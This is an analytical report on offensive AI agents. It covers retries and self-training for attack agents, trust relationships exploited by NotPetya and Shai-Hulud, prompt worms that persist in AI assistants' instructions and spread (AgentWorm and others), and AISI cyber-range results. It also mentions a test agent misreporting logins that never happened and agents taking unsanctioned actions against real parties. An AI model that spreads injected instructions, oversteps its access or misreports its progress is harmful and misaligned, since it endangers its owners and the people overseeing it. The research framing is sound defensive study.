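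What an agent learns on one network helps on another only if the systems are similar. Two companies may use the same shop software with different versions, settings and account names. The web server may need access to the file server at one company, while segmentation blocks that connection at the other. A map of which hosts trust which is among the most useful things an intruder can learn about a network, but hardly any of it applies to the next one. The lessons that transfer are mostly advice on where to look, and a capable model already has much of that from training.

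### Looking up new flaws

In the Langflow case, an agent used a ready-made exploit for a flaw published after its model's training ended. A harness can also give the agent written descriptions of such flaws. Guan and colleagues tested this on three hosts with flaws that became public in April and May 2026. Their agent used a 2025 model, which they had not retrained, and gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts.

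Two of the three flaws allowed privilege escalation in Linux. Given a single document with public exploit instructions, the agent succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on these two. The third, in a programming tool called Marimo, let an intruder in without a password, and the agent succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts. The agent followed and adapted published instructions, which is much easier than working out an attack from only the announcement of a flaw. Because the test network was sealed, the agent also didn't have to find the right page on the open internet.

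Any copy that can look up published information can learn from it, even if no copy has yet broken into anything. The information can stay useful to attackers for years. One of the Toronto agent's other targets was open to EternalBlue nine years after Microsoft's patch. Attackers can also use new information quickly. They were exploiting the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure, according to a security firm's report that Guan and colleagues cite, though that figure doesn't show that AI agents were responsible.

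### What retries can achieve

If an agent fails to break into a host, it or another copy can try again. Guan and colleagues report that 44% of their agent's exploitation attempts succeeded. If every attempt on a host had that chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of five attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.56⁵, or about 94%.

After a week, the agent had in fact taken an average of 23.1 hosts out of the 31.3 whose flaws it had identified, which is 74%. (The paper describes this as a share of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of all 33 hosts.)

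Most hosts did not get five attempts, which explains part of the difference. Over 15 runs the agents made 996 attempts, or about two per host in each run. The 44% success rate may also be too high. The paper's counts for individual hosts add up to 337 successes, or 34% of the attempts, so the higher figure probably leaves out attempts in which the agent never identified the flaw. At 34%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 87% of the time.

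The assumption that attempts are independent is also wrong. All 15 attempts on one host succeeded, but only one of 54 succeeded on another. If every attempt had a 34% chance of success, the probability of one or fewer successes in 54 attempts would be less than one in a hundred million.

For example, an agent might have an 80% chance per attempt against one host and an 8% chance against another, which again averages 44%. With five attempts at each, it would almost certainly take the easy host but would have only a 34% chance of taking the hard one. On average, it would take 67% of such hosts, not the 94% expected if its chance were 44% against each, because many of its retries go to the host it is bad at attacking.

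Failures of this kind are correlated, so after one failure another is more likely. Copies running the same model have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to misread the same clue. If a host can be entered only with a password, every attempt fails until one of the copies finds it. A failed attack can also leave the target service unresponsive, so that even a correct exploit fails afterwards. Retries help most with mistakes that vary between attempts, such as a misplaced quotation mark in the exploit code, and help very little when a necessary fact is missing.

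Hard hosts also distort the per-attempt rate. An agent stops attacking a host once it has taken it, so easy hosts contribute few attempts and hard ones contribute many. In the invented pair, an agent that stops after a success or five attempts would make about 1.2 attempts on the easy host and 4.3 on the hard one. Its overall success rate per attempt would be about 24%, although its average chance against the two hosts is 44%. Guan and colleagues therefore calculate a rate for each host and average those rates when they compare kinds of flaw. The averages are 52% for catalogued flaws and 55% for more general weaknesses, such as careless settings. An agent with a low per-attempt rate may therefore do better against a typical host than that rate suggests, although the retry formula still overstates its chances against a difficult one.

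### Training the model itself

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget without outside help. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The main test was 36 hacking puzzles from a high-school competition, and in each one the agent had to recover a hidden piece of text. It solved 58% of them with a single try at each.

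The researchers tested five methods: more tries, more steps per try, rewriting the instructions after each failure, retraining the model on its own successes, and redesigning the agent's workflow. With eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, costing less than $36, an attacker could improve the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point, to more than about 81% of the puzzles solved.

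Guan and colleagues mention prompt refinement and self-training together when they cite this gain, but Wei and colleagues tested the methods separately, and prompt refinement did best. After each failure, the model reads the record of that attempt, adds advice to its instructions and starts the puzzle again. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to keeping notes than to retraining. Some of the gain came from having several tries, since the 58% was the score with only one.

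Self-training did change the weights. The agent worked through 54 practice puzzles, and the researchers retrained the model on its 33 successful runs. After five passes, the retrained model did better than the original on the separate test puzzles, however many tries it had. Ten passes raised its single-try score on the practice puzzles further, but its answers became less varied and it gained less from repeated tries. Training on past successes can make repeated tries more likely to fail together.

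An agent can restart a laboratory puzzle from the same position as often as it likes, but its actions on a live network can lock accounts, crash services and prompt defenders to change passwords. Wei and colleagues count penetration tests among the tasks where an attacker cannot simply start over, and they expect prompt refinement to work mainly where resets are possible. Attackers without resets have to do most of their improving before the attack.

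Retraining also needs a reliable way to identify successes. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits self-improvement because it is usually obvious whether the intruder got the secret. That is true of the final goal, but ARTEMIS's imaginary logins show that an agent can misjudge the steps on the way. Retraining on such mistakes would build them into the model, where they are much harder to correct than in a list of notes.

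Other obstacles to self-training might matter more than the amount of data. The Toronto agent took over about 23 hosts in a typical week, not far short of the 33 successes used for self-training. But the agent's successes all came from one network, so a model trained on them might learn features specific to that network and do worse elsewhere. To check for this, the attacker would need separate tasks, as Wei and colleagues had. Chips used for training would also be unavailable for planning attacks, and copies of the agent would have to send one another the changes to the model's weights, which takes far more data than sending a password. The Toronto agent never changed its model's weights.

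An attacker can train an agent more easily between attacks than during one. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who studies a victim's systems, builds a replica and trains an agent on it offline, resetting the replica as often as the budget allows. The attacker then uses the improved agent on the real network, where it may get only one chance.

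## Moving into networks that trust the compromised machine

The intruder got into the invented company's file server because that server accepted the web server's password. One system trusts another when it accepts the other's identity, software or messages. An intruder who controls the trusted system can abuse whatever the system that trusts it will accept.

Security staff often draw these relationships as a graph, with a dot for each system and an arrow (an "edge") for each relationship. An arrow from the web server to the file server means that the file server trusts the web server, so whoever controls the web server can get into the file server. One of these relationships is usually more useful to an attack agent than another vulnerability, because a valid password normally works the first time, while Guan and colleagues call their agent's use of exploits "fundamentally fragile".

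### Where the arrows come from

Reusing passwords creates paths between machines. If two servers have the same administrator password, an intruder who learns it on one can enter the other, and a diagram of the company's network won't show the connection. Single sign-on removes many of these passwords. An employee logs in once to an identity service, and the company's other applications rely on that service to identify the employee. But this concentrates trust in the identity service. An intruder who steals a login session can enter every application that employee is allowed to use, and one who controls the identity service can enter every application as any employee.

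Many companies also run a management server, which installs software and changes settings on their other machines. The server needs administrator rights on every machine it manages, so an intruder who takes it over can install malware on all of them the same way the staff install updates.

A company's network often trusts machines outside it too. A supplier that maintains the company's payroll system may have a permanent remote login. A program that updates itself accepts new code from its maker, usually after checking a digital signature. The signature shows that the maker signed the code, but not that the maker's network was uncompromised. Developers also download ready-made code, called packages, from public registries, and one application can depend on hundreds of packages by people its developer has never heard of.

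AI agents have added trust relationships that work through text. An agent that reads email, group chats or shared documents should treat their contents as information, but a language model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. If the agent acts on what it reads, anyone who can send it text has some influence over what it does.

### One administrator login among ten hosts

Suppose the company has ten hosts: the web server, the file server, the database server, an accounts server that runs its tax software, a management server, the administrator's laptop and four staff laptops. The intruder has full control of the web server and wants administrator control of as many others as possible.

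The backup password on the web server opens the file server and was reused for the administrator account on the accounts server, so two arrows lead out of the web server. The database server saves its nightly copy to the file server, which adds a third arrow. The administrator's laptop has an arrow to the management server, which has arrows to all nine other hosts. That makes 13 arrows, but the intruder can follow only the two from the web server, because no arrows lead out of the file server or the accounts server, and so ends up with three hosts, including the web server.

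Now suppose that yesterday the administrator logged in to the accounts server with an account that works on every machine in the company. Such a login can leave a reusable credential in the server's memory, where an intruder who controls the server can steal it. That one login adds nine arrows, from the accounts server to every other machine.

| Situation | Hosts lost if the intruder starts on the web server | Hosts lost if the intruder starts on the accounts server |
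|---|---|---|
| No administrator credential on the accounts server | 3 | 1 |
| Administrator credential left on the accounts server | 10 | 10 |
| Credential left, but the accounts server has its own password | 2 | 10 |
| Credential left, but the management server can't reach one staff laptop | 10 | 10 |

Giving the accounts server its own password removes one arrow and reduces the loss from ten hosts to two. Removing the arrow from the management server to a laptop doesn't reduce the loss in this case, because the attacker can log in to that laptop directly with the stolen credential. The company can't judge how much removing an arrow would help without knowing which other routes lead to the same host.

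The separate password doesn't help if the intruder reaches the accounts server another way, such as through a tampered update to the tax software. Something very similar happened to the shipping company Maersk in 2017.

### NotPetya

NotPetya spread on 27 and 28 June 2017. Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) traced the initial infections to the update service of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian company whose finance software was popular in the country. Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom blamed Russia, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. The malware encrypted hard drives and looked like ransomware, but Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said its makers designed it to destroy systems.

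Inside a network, NotPetya tried EternalBlue, the exploit that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier. It also stole login credentials from each machine and tried them on others. Banks described how it spread through Maersk in a 2019 London conference talk, covered by Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue, but it ran M.E.Doc on a server that was waiting to move to the cloud. The day before the attack, a domain administrator had logged in to that server to inventory it. NotPetya stole this administrator's credential first, and a domain administrator's account works across a company's whole Windows network.

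Banks said NotPetya infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, at which point "it basically ran out of things to infect". It destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 1,000 of Maersk's 1,200 applications, and the company lost $350 million in revenue. At one of Banks's previous employers, nobody had permanent administrator rights, and staff had to request them for a limited period. He guessed that under that rule NotPetya would have hit 400 to 500 of Maersk's machines. This is only a guess from someone recommending the rule, but if it is right, one credential let NotPetya infect more than a hundred times as many machines on a network that had the right patch.

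The worldwide total is uncertain. Microsoft (2017) reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the malware, and observed infections in another 64 countries. According to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*, Microsoft's data showed fewer than 20,000 infected machines in all, over 70% of them in Ukraine. Maersk's count alone is about three times that. Microsoft's figure looks too low because it depends on machines that could still report to the company, and a machine with an encrypted drive probably couldn't.

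Microsoft escaped NotPetya after cutting all of Ukraine off from its network. Its security chief, Bret Arsenault, learned at 4:13 one morning that a supplier's device in Ukraine had been infected. In ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*, he recalls having seconds to decide. Microsoft was closing its books for the financial year, so disconnecting a whole country had a real downside, and nobody can know whether the infection would otherwise have got through.

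Maersk has since automated this kind of decision, so its systems disconnect a suspicious device before anyone contacts the owner. When a related attack called Bad Rabbit reached an employee's computer in Russia, no other Maersk device was affected. Banks credits the automation, though he admits the two attacks weren't identical.

### Shai-Hulud

The Shai-Hulud worm spread by using developers' permission to publish code. It appeared in September 2025 in npm, the largest registry of JavaScript code packages, and compromised over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cyber defence agency, CISA.

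When the worm ran on a developer's machine, it searched for credentials to GitHub, where many developers keep their code, and to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It sent the credentials to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud. NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains that the worm then logged in to npm as that developer, put its code into other packages and published the new versions. When other developers installed those versions, the worm stole their credentials too.

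In each round, the worm spread from a package to the people who installed it, and from a developer's machine to the packages that developer could publish. Both steps used npm as designed, so there was no software bug to patch. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm.

That ended the first wave, which the advisory *Shai-Hulud npm supply chain worm* (2025) dates to 15–18 September, but attackers could still use the same route. In October npm limited the lifetime of its newer access tokens to 90 days, with seven days as the default, and on 19 November it permanently cancelled an older type. The second wave began on 21 November, and NCSC NZ's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 compromised packages. Shorter-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them, but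 they help much less against a worm that publishes from the developer's own machine within minutes of stealing the token.

The figures for both waves are counts of packages, not people or machines, so a package that nobody installed during those days would count as much as one with millions of users.

### What a reasoning agent would add

Neither worm contained an AI model, and a model would have slowed NotPetya down at Maersk. A language model takes time to choose each action, and no such choices are needed once a worm has a credential that works everywhere. An attack agent could avoid the delay by doing what NotPetya did and running an ordinary program to try the credential on every machine.

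An agent would have an advantage over a worm once the obvious routes ran out. In Banks's hypothetical, in which Maersk had no permanent administrator rights, NotPetya would have stopped at about 500 machines because both of its methods of spreading had failed. An agent could read what was stored on those machines. It might find a password in a maintenance note, learn from an email which supplier had remote access, or recognise the management server and attack it before any laptops. At the invented company, a worm like NotPetya would be stuck on two hosts once the accounts server had its own password. An agent would search the file server's documents for another route, though there might not be one.

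Shai-Hulud also collected cloud keys that it didn't need for spreading through npm. Its operators could use them later, but a person would first have to work out what each key gave access to. An agent could do that as soon as it found the keys, and so move from a registry into a company's cloud servers. The agent would make mistakes that fixed code doesn't, such as trying a key on the wrong service, and some of those would alert the company.

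*The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, an opinion piece from 2026, predicts that such a worm will start in an open-source project that uses AI tools to write or review code, spread with credentials it finds on the infected machine, and switch techniques from one attack to the next. Criminals have already combined a package-registry worm with attacks on AI tools. *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm* describes malicious packages, disclosed in February 2026, that targeted developers' AI assistants through the descriptions of the assistants' tools. Cloudflare, npm and GitHub took the packages down.

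### Worms that spread through AI agents

AI assistants are attractive targets because they already have their owners' credentials and permission to act. A self-copying prompt takes over an assistant and spreads through it, using the computing power that runs the assistant's own model.

Morris II, an early example named after the 1988 worm, spread among email assistants that saved incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when drafting a reply. A poisoned message contained instructions to copy its text into the reply, which the recipient's assistant would then save. The instructions could also make the assistant add private information from its owner's mail. Researchers tested Morris II on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in one setup about one in five generated messages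 compromised a new assistant. The private information went to other people in the chain, not necessarily to the attacker. Nobody has observed Morris II on public email.

#### AgentWorm

Newer assistants keep notes between sessions and can run commands, so a malicious prompt can persist and do more. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack persuades an assistant to add the worm's text to the files of standing instructions that its model reads at the start of every session. From then on, the assistant carries out the attacker's task whenever it restarts and sends the text to other assistants in group chats.

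The first version of the study, *ClawWorm*, reported a 64.5% success rate in 1,800 trials on four models. The current version adds a fifth model and reports 63% in 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the target assistant stored the text, carried out the task after a restart and then sent the text on in a routine conversation. The infected assistant had up to three attempts at each target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% by the third.

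Infection rates also differed between models: Kimi-K2.5 was infected in 40% of trials and Minimax-M2.5 in 84%. Using Minimax-M2.5, their default model, Zhang and colleagues also tried three ways of delivering the text and measured how far it could spread with each in chains of up to five hops.

| How the text reached the next assistant | Success rate, all five models | Average length of chain, out of five hops |
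|---|---|---|
| An add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| A message containing the text itself | 55% | 3.0 |
| A link to the attacker's web page | 51% | 4.1 |

Add-ons worked best because the assistants accepted software from a public marketplace more readily than a request from a stranger, which fits the history of Shai-Hulud. Direct messages weakened soonest because each model reworded the text a little, until a firm instruction had become a vague suggestion. Add-ons and web pages stay the same however many assistants use them.

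Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 assistants. If each assistant meets five others per round, an infected assistant running even the most resistant model infects two others on average, and if owners clean up 5% of cases per round, about 95% of the assistants end up infected. If owners clean up half the cases per round, the infection dies out when each assistant meets only one other, but persists when it meets two.

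The projection probably overstates the danger. It assumes that every assistant can come into contact with every other and that the laboratory success rate holds throughout. The test channels had no ordinary conversation to distract the assistants, and nobody was there to notice one assistant asking another to change its instructions. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice.

The researchers also found a setting that stopped the worm completely. OpenClaw can run an assistant's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the software discards after each session, so the worm's text never reaches the permanent instructions. Blocking dangerous commands did not stop the worm from spreading, because the assistant still stored the text and passed it on without carrying out the attacker's task. None of the 82 readable configuration files they found on GitHub had the sandbox switched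 on, though many were templates or backups rather than files from running systems.

#### Crossing between platforms

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested whether a worm written for OpenClaw could spread beyond it. They used three open-source agent platforms, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. They wrote a program that searches a platform's source code to find stored files whose contents the platform later feeds back to the model. A second system rewrote the worm's text so that its meaning would survive summarising and paraphrasing, which had shortened AgentWorm's direct-message chains.

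The worm travelled three hops on each platform and three hops between platforms, with no human action after the first message. Many agents run on a schedule to check for unfinished work, and when an infected agent ran, it read the stored text and sent it on. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the text to one that could run any command, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. In the graph, that message is an arrow the attacker can follow from the weaker agent to the more powerful one.

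The study shows that the worm can cross platforms but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. It reports most results as a tick or a cross, without the number of attempts. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied 100% of the time, but both were well behind the best models by May 2026, when the study appeared. With messaging disabled, an infected agent stayed infected but could not spread the worm.

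An attack can also spread between assistants that never exchange messages, through the documents their users share. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates this with people who each have a private assistant. A poisoned report gets into one assistant's memory, and that assistant later reproduces the attack in a document that somebody else's assistant reads. In the larger simulations, which had at most 12 assistants, the attack reached 60–80% of those running on GPT-5.6 Luna and travelled up to eight hops. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the full text in each new document. Without outbound network access, the assistants had to reproduce the text from memory, and it degraded with each hop.

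#### How far the threat goes at present

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how a prompt worm spreads when it has fewer direct connections. They put six coding agents on a shared project and infected one with an ideology to spread, such as a passion for whales or the supremacy of AI. In one arrangement, the infected agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one, which could message the rest. Adoption was far lower in the second arrangement because the agent in the middle usually didn't pass the idea on.

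These worms had been tuned for the first arrangement, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. When the researchers tuned new worms to survive being passed along a chain, some kept spreading for ten hops. The spread also depended on where an agent stored the text. Agents that saved it in the instructions loaded at every start infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file, which they often overlooked later.

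In one study, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all infections, even when the researchers tuned worms to get past it. But the strongest warning that Zhang and colleagues tried against AgentWorm only reduced its success rate from 65% to 37%. The two studies used mostly different models, and AgentWorm could arrive in an add-on as well as by persuasion, so a warning that protects one group of agents may not protect another.

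The worms largely failed on a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the worms' text. One hybrid worm had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash, but it relied on a conventional malicious script to infect each agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading prompts on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

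One reason is that attackers seldom need a prompt worm. Agents that work together often share a machine, so compromising one of them gives an attacker access to the machine, and on an open social network an attacker can flood everyone with posts. A prompt worm becomes more useful when the agent with the valuable permissions takes input only from other agents in its network. Companies that divide work among specialised agents are building networks of this kind.

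## Complete attacks in simulated company networks

Stealing the invented company's database took only a few steps, but the same kind of attack on a larger company can take dozens of steps and several days. Researchers test whether an agent can complete every step in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks.

Agents do much worse at whole attacks than at the separate skills involved. In tests by the firm Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on average 94% of the time at short, well-defined network-attack tasks, but only 27% of the time in long scenarios, which require planning and recovery from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 59%, respectively.

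Models with equal scores on short tasks can also perform differently in a long attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gives an example in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks at every level of difficulty, but in a 32-step simulated attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

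### How failures add up over 32 steps

If an agent has the same chance of success at every step and a single failure ends the attack, its chance of finishing is the chance per step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 98% per step, an agent finishes a 32-step attack about 52% of the time (0.98³²). At 90% per step, it finishes only about 3% of the time, although it would probably look reliable in a test of a single step.

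An agent is far more likely to finish all 32 steps if it can retry after a failure. The table shows the chance of finishing, assuming each retry is as likely to succeed as the attempt before it.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt per step | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 77% |

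Over a long attack, recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. An agent that fails 20% of its attempts but gets three tries at each step will finish more often than one that fails 2% but gets only one try. To recover, the agent has to notice its mistake, and ARTEMIS did not notice that its supposed logins had never happened.

The table is too favorable to agents in one respect. An agent that fails at an obstacle tends to fail again when it retries, as the self-spreading agent built by Guan and colleagues did. That agent could move on to another host, but an agent that needs one particular database has to get past the obstacle or find a way around it.

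The ability to recover from setbacks also seems to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, kept track of an attack through repeated failures and abandoned approaches that didn't work. In the same long scenarios, GLM-5.2 often finished the reconnaissance or an early exploit but never completed a full scenario.

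### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 hosts in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

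Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16 steps. By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

If every step were equally hard and no retries were possible, an agent would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. An improvement of about 2 percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks, but it might barely show up in a test of single skills.

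The later steps were evidently harder than the early ones, though. If the chance of success had been 96.3% at every step, the unsuccessful attempts would have ended after about 12 steps on average, but AISI's figures imply that Mythos Preview's seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18.

Later models have come close to completing the whole range. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI's July chart shows GPT-5.6 Sol in first place, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, with both averaging close to all 32 steps. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an average of 28.5 steps for the most capable American models. Kimi K3, which attackers can download, averaged 17 steps and completed the whole attack in one attempt in ten.

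Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, ends in an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it proved harder than The Last Ones. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April. AISI cautioned that this showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts. If all steps within a range are equally hard, that means a success rate of about 84% per step, compared with 98.4% for the same checkpoint on The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor way to compare the difficulty of two ranges.

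AISI runs its tests under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### What more computing buys

A model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. These are unrelated to the access tokens that prove identity to a system. Each action an agent takes uses more tokens, so a token limit restricts how long it can work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more.

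An attacker needs little money and no skill to use a larger token budget. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. One attempt with Opus therefore costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek.

Those 70 attempts may achieve little. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even then. If its attempts all stop at the same obstacle, buying more won't get it any further. GLM-5.2 shows the same limit. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled with most of the attack still to do. AISI points out that one can't tell from such a record whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain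 a long plan.

### How fast the institute thinks ability is growing

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving, using a measure called a time horizon. Its researchers work out how long different hacking tasks take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether those two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

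The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tasks can no longer measure its limit.

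These doubling times come from self-contained tasks, not the ranges, and AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. They are therefore a poor guide to when an agent will manage a long attack. A 20-hour task is a little over six doublings beyond Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, which at 4.7 months each would take until early 2028. Mythos Preview finished a 20-hour range in April 2026. It did not strictly break the trend, because it had 40 times as many tokens and finished in fewer than 80% of attempts, but an attacker can buy the extra tokens and doesn't need to succeed 80% of the time.

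### Incalmo and the share of the harness

*Incalmo* (2025) provides the best evidence of how much the harness can contribute. Singer and colleagues assembled 40 simulated networks in which an attacker has to move through several hosts, as the intruders did in the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Leading models using the best earlier techniques largely failed. Agents using the researchers' harness, also called Incalmo, succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. The successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each.

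In Incalmo, the model chooses broad tasks and specialised components work out the details, so the model has fewer chances to go wrong. If a model gets each decision right 95% of the time and an attack requires 32 correct decisions, it would finish 19% of attacks. If it had to make only eight decisions and the components reliably did the rest, it would finish 66%.

Singer and colleagues found that this division of labour mattered more than the size of the model. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, inexpensive model, succeeded in most of the networks. This fits the view of Guan and colleagues that, without a good harness, small models look less dangerous than they are. Once such a harness is public, it helps every attacker who can run a small model.

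Results from the ranges suggest the opposite. AISI ran The Last Ones with a fairly standard harness, and changing the model was enough to raise the average number of steps completed from 11 to over 28. The two findings are easier to reconcile if a harness mostly helps with work its developers could foresee. Its components can reliably carry out familiar techniques, but the model has to work out anything they don't cover. No harness has made a small model succeed at anything like AISI's newest range.

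### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weak defences and a route that its designers built in. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has no deliberate route to the goal, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had found ways through it.

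The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows accounts are split into three separately managed groups, for office work, administration and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and each host runs software that looks for attacks. An agent starts without credentials on a machine that can contact the network. It has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research systems, which amounts to taking control of those systems.

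| Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

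In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, with nearly perfect results. But it failed every attempt to finish Zero Energy, a well-defended network that other models did finish.

Besides using known techniques, the successful models formed theories about how a protected service behaved, ran experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. Many of the experiments presumably failed, but an agent can still use a failed experiment to improve its next attempt. The retry table does not account for this improvement.

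GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 78% would still do so about one time in twenty. All twelve attempts were against the same network, Zero Energy, so they show that the agent can dependably defeat that network but don't establish that it could defeat twelve different companies.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a mistake in that network's router settings let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing hosts. The models may therefore have skipped a stage that would have stopped or slowed some attempts. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards.

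These gaps may explain why GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on AISI's hardened network in every finished run, even though Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets were current, off-the-shelf products, and the model had to attack each one directly. A company network has many systems that trust one another, and a single oversight in how they fit together can be enough for an attack to succeed. Real administrators make such oversights too, so the router mistake weakens Zero Energy more as a test of perfect defences than as a test of ordinary ones.

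### Differences from a real network

In The Last Ones, the agent starts inside the company's network, and in Zero Energy it starts with a machine that can contact the network. An attacker targeting a real company usually has to get that access first.

The Last Ones also guarantees that a route exists. An agent that gets stuck there is right to keep looking, but on a real network it might use its whole budget looking for a route that doesn't exist. ARTEMIS worked on a live network without planted flaws, but it earned points for separate findings and never had to link them into a complete attack. Zero Energy doesn't guarantee a route, but it is only a single network.

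A network's size and disorder have less predictable effects. Zero Energy is small, has no employees or forgotten old systems, and runs entirely on the company's own hardware. Most organisations rely on cloud services, including for checking identities. An agent in a large company would have to search through more irrelevant material, but it would also find more reused passwords and neglected servers. Zero Energy has no equivalent of Maersk's server that was waiting to move to the cloud.

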